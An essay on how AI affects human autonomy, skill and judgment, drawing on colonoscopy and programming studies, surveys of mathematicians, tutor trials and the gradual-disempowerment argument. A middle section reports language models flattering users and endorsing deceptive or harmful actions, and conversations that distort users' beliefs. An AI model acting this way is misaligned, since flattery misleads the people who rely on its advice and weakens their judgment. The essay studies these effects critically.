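Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, argues that autonomy requires a person to understand the situation, be competent to decide, and choose voluntarily. AI can strengthen or weaken all three conditions. For instance, it could explain an insurance policy to a patient, help her compare treatments and tell her about one that her doctor never mentioned. Hofmann chose examples from the literature for their clarity and originality, so the article shows how people might gain or lose autonomy but not how often they do.

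The best-known evidence of lost competence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out these growths on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one growth in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without the AI (22.4%).

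The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and busy doctors may miss more. Even with AI, the doctors found growths in only 25.3% of patients in that period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. The AI may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer growths to find.

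A hospital might accept some loss of skill anyway. Suppose that doctors find growths in six more patients per hundred with AI than they did before it was introduced, and in six fewer when it is switched off. Overall, they will find growths in more patients than before as long as AI is available for more than half of examinations. If it is available for 95% of them, the average gain is 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 6 = 5.4 patients per hundred. The more dependable the AI is, the fewer growths doctors miss on average because of lost skill. But if the system failed for a month, every patient examined that month would have a doctor who was worse at finding growths than before AI was introduced.

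### Skills that people never learn

The Polish doctors had learned their skill before AI arrived. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), studied people who were still learning. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Only some could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

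The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most to check an AI's work. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better than those who had it write the code for them. But they chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn.

How widely these results apply is unclear. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies can see which tasks people do with their systems, but not whether those people are getting better at doing them alone. Controlled experiments measure that, but only for small groups, and the results depend heavily on how the AI interacts with people. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population. She proposes following people who agree to share their usage records, testing them without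 AI, and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

### Advice that people like

Hofmann's condition of voluntariness is about whether a choice is the person's own. An AI system can steer people by the order in which it lists options or by the defaults it sets. People may also have no alternative to using it. In Hofmann's example, residents of a town can get public benefits only through an AI scheduling system, so they have to accept its conditions even if they find them objectionable. Making the system more accurate would not give them an alternative.

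People can also hand over their judgment willingly. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that Claude might be disempowering users. About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 their value judgments, and one in 6,000 their actions. Some users, for example, sent a partner messages written by Claude and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

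These rates are low, and they measure the potential for harm, since the researchers could seldom see what happened afterwards. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly than others. Their ratings fell below average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's judgment or words, but not when they had acted on a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

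Flattery has a similar appeal. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

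The models in that study are no longer current, but Queen and Zou's retest of old findings suggests that models' tendency to praise whatever a user prefers has grown stronger. Flattery is a technical fault, and developers could train models to flatter less. This is difficult because they also train models on what users like and compete for those users. Greater accuracy might make the problem worse, because someone who gets correct answers from a model about medicine and tax law has more reason to believe its answer that her sister is being unreasonable.

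### Proofs that no one understands

Mathematics comes close to a real version of the "suppose it were fixed" test. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. If a proof passes, it is correct, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People only have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. DeepTech's Chinese-language article *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and produced about 17 million lines of Lean code. Members of the Lean community compiled the code independently, and it passed.

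Nobody yet understands the proof. All of the code is open to inspection, but reading it at ten lines a minute would take about 17 years of full-time work, and the reader might still not know why the hypothesis is true. One young mathematician compares such proofs to a bridge between two mountain peaks whose planks are all sound, but a person who has never climbed down into the valley cannot see why the bridge had to be there.

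Mathematicians have started writing a human-readable guide to the proof, so AI may eventually increase human understanding in this case. Etingof (2026), in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, tells young mathematicians to "make the most of AI in order to know more mathematics". According to DeepTech, the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau called the proof a good omen. He expects mathematics to become more like physics or chemistry, with machines supplying an answer and people working out what explains it. He thinks the taste to recognise which questions are worth asking will be the hardest human ability to replace. But mathematicians have acquired that taste largely by struggling with problems, including easy ones that AI can now solve in minutes.

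### What young mathematicians think

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, of the MIT mathematics department, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* in October 2026. They meant to survey only their own department, but the questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions answered. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had been in the summer, and 9% said they were more likely. About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. Almost all the respondents answered before October's many AI results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

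Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in explaining the proofs that machines find and drawing out their ideas. More than half of survey respondents would rather leave the profession than do only this work, according to DeepTech, and some doubted that anyone would pay for it. Most said they had chosen mathematics to understand a field deeply or to create and appreciate beauty, while solving problems ranked third among their reasons.

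People who are worried about AI may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and some who say they might leave may stay. Much of the worry is also about jobs. One respondent compared the $40,000 a year a university pays a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of computing for a professor. A university could solve that problem by employing young mathematicians anyway. But some answers describe a loss of training. Students who went to their supervisor with a difficulty were told to ask AI, and professors sent junior colleagues AI-written proofs to check.

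Other mathematicians are more optimistic about what AI will do for their own work, at least in the near future. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports this view from many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed in Philadelphia earlier in 2026, who ranged from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. Even so, the risk to judgment is probably greater for beginners, because a student who uses AI the way a professor does may never form the judgment that the professor developed years ago and now uses AI to extend.

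### Making authors explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has written new rules to deal with authors who do not understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce a paper that solves an important open problem without knowing why the problem matters. Such an author could not answer questions from the audience, and answering questions is much of the point of a conference.

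For STOC's 2027 meeting, authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it, and no author may appear on more than five papers. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. Even with these rules, STOC received 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

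The rules require more than a correct result, but they can't guarantee much understanding. An author could learn a good script written by AI, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want universities to rely more on discussions, mentoring and oral examinations when they hire and train mathematicians. They think the profession should care less about who proved something first and more about "intellectual agency", which includes understanding, judgment and the ability to explain.

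Aougab (2026) defends this priority in *Navigating the AI crisis*. Aougab thinks mathematics is by definition something people do, so it would be dead if people stopped, however many theorems machines went on to prove. If mathematics existed only to produce truths, Aougab argues, society should divide its resources among people, computers and planks of wood according to how many truths each can produce.

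An engineer who needs a theorem to design a bridge has no reason to care whether the mathematics is beautiful, and neither do the people who drive across. They need a correct result, which Lean can provide. Aougab's argument explains what mathematicians would lose if they handed over the work. It doesn't extend easily to insurance, because people don't generally go into claims processing to create or appreciate beauty.

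### Answers and hints

Trials of AI tutors, which are meant to improve skills, help show how much depends on design. In a randomised trial that Google DeepMind reported in June 2026, teachers in Sierra Leone led classes that used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. That is more than the children would usually gain in a year. The stronger pupils gained most.

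Liu and colleagues reported the opposite in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026). In their trial with 30 instructors at a US university, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. In a third trial, which Oreopoulos and Low reported in August, 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor. The pupils seldom used the tutor, and they made small gains, similar to those from the exercises alone.

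The trials differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the results to a single difference. An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the tutor's design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey either one of two tutors, both built on GPT-4, or no tutor. One tutor behaved like an ordinary chatbot, and students could ask it for answers. The other had instructions to give hints that teachers had prepared, without revealing the solution.

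Students scored 48% higher on practice problems with the chatbot tutor and 127% higher with the tutor that gave hints. On a later exam without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had a tutor, while those who had received hints scored about the same as students without one. The hint design therefore prevented the harm but did not improve the students' mathematics.

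A developer of such a tutor would have to choose between the two designs, and students in a hurry would probably prefer the one that gives answers. An insurer faces a similar choice. Its system could show a reviewer the relevant pages but withhold its own decision until she has entered hers. She would get more practice but take longer over each claim.

### When nobody needs people to decide

Competition could remove that choice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies now serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need their work. If AI does that work better, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. For instance, a government funded mainly by taxes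 from AI companies would depend less on its citizens and might represent them less well.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge to lose business to firms that don't. They also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, before it can replace them. The young mathematicians who are thinking of leaving fit this prediction, and an insurer that hired no more trainees would too. Each decision not to train someone then increases the need for AI. People might not notice for a long time that they are losing influence, because they could be getting richer throughout.

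On this account, even if every AI system did exactly what its designers intended, each firm would still have reason to replace its staff. The argument is therefore a serious challenge to anyone who expects technical work to protect human agency. But it is mostly a prediction from incentives, and the share of US output that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that older machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic but leaves people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

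*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI will keep progressing while people gradually lose power. Societies can also intervene, as Illinois did with its law that allows only a clinical peer to refuse treatment. The law applies to every insurer in the state, so insurers that employ doctors to make these decisions don't lose business there to competitors that use none. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that rich AI companies can lobby to change such laws.

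### What practice can preserve

People have given up many skills without regret. Hardly anyone misses doing long division by hand, and few patients care whether their doctor can still do it. A lost skill matters more if people need it to check the machine or to manage when the machine fails, or if they valued using it for its own sake, as the young mathematicians did.

An insurer could maintain the first kind of skill by having its staff decide some ordinary claims without AI. Suppose they decide 5% of a million claims a year and get 2% of them wrong, while the system would get 0.1% wrong. The staff would make 1,000 mistakes on those 50,000 claims, where the system would have made 50. If half of the 950 extra mistakes are refusals, 475 more patients a year would be wrongly refused so that the staff can stay in practice.

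The staff could practise on old claims instead, as pilots practise emergencies in a simulator. Reviewing 50,000 old claims at ten minutes each would take about five full-time employees a year, and their mistakes would not harm patients. The insurer could slip in known errors, so that reviewers who rarely see real ones learn to recognise them and find out when they have missed one. It could also ask trainees to explain their decisions to an experienced colleague, which would test their understanding better than a video would.

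These measures address skill and, to some extent, understanding. They would not satisfy Danaher or Eisikovits and Feldman, who want people to take part in real decisions. A reviewer could become excellent at deciding old claims and still have no say in what happens to a patient.
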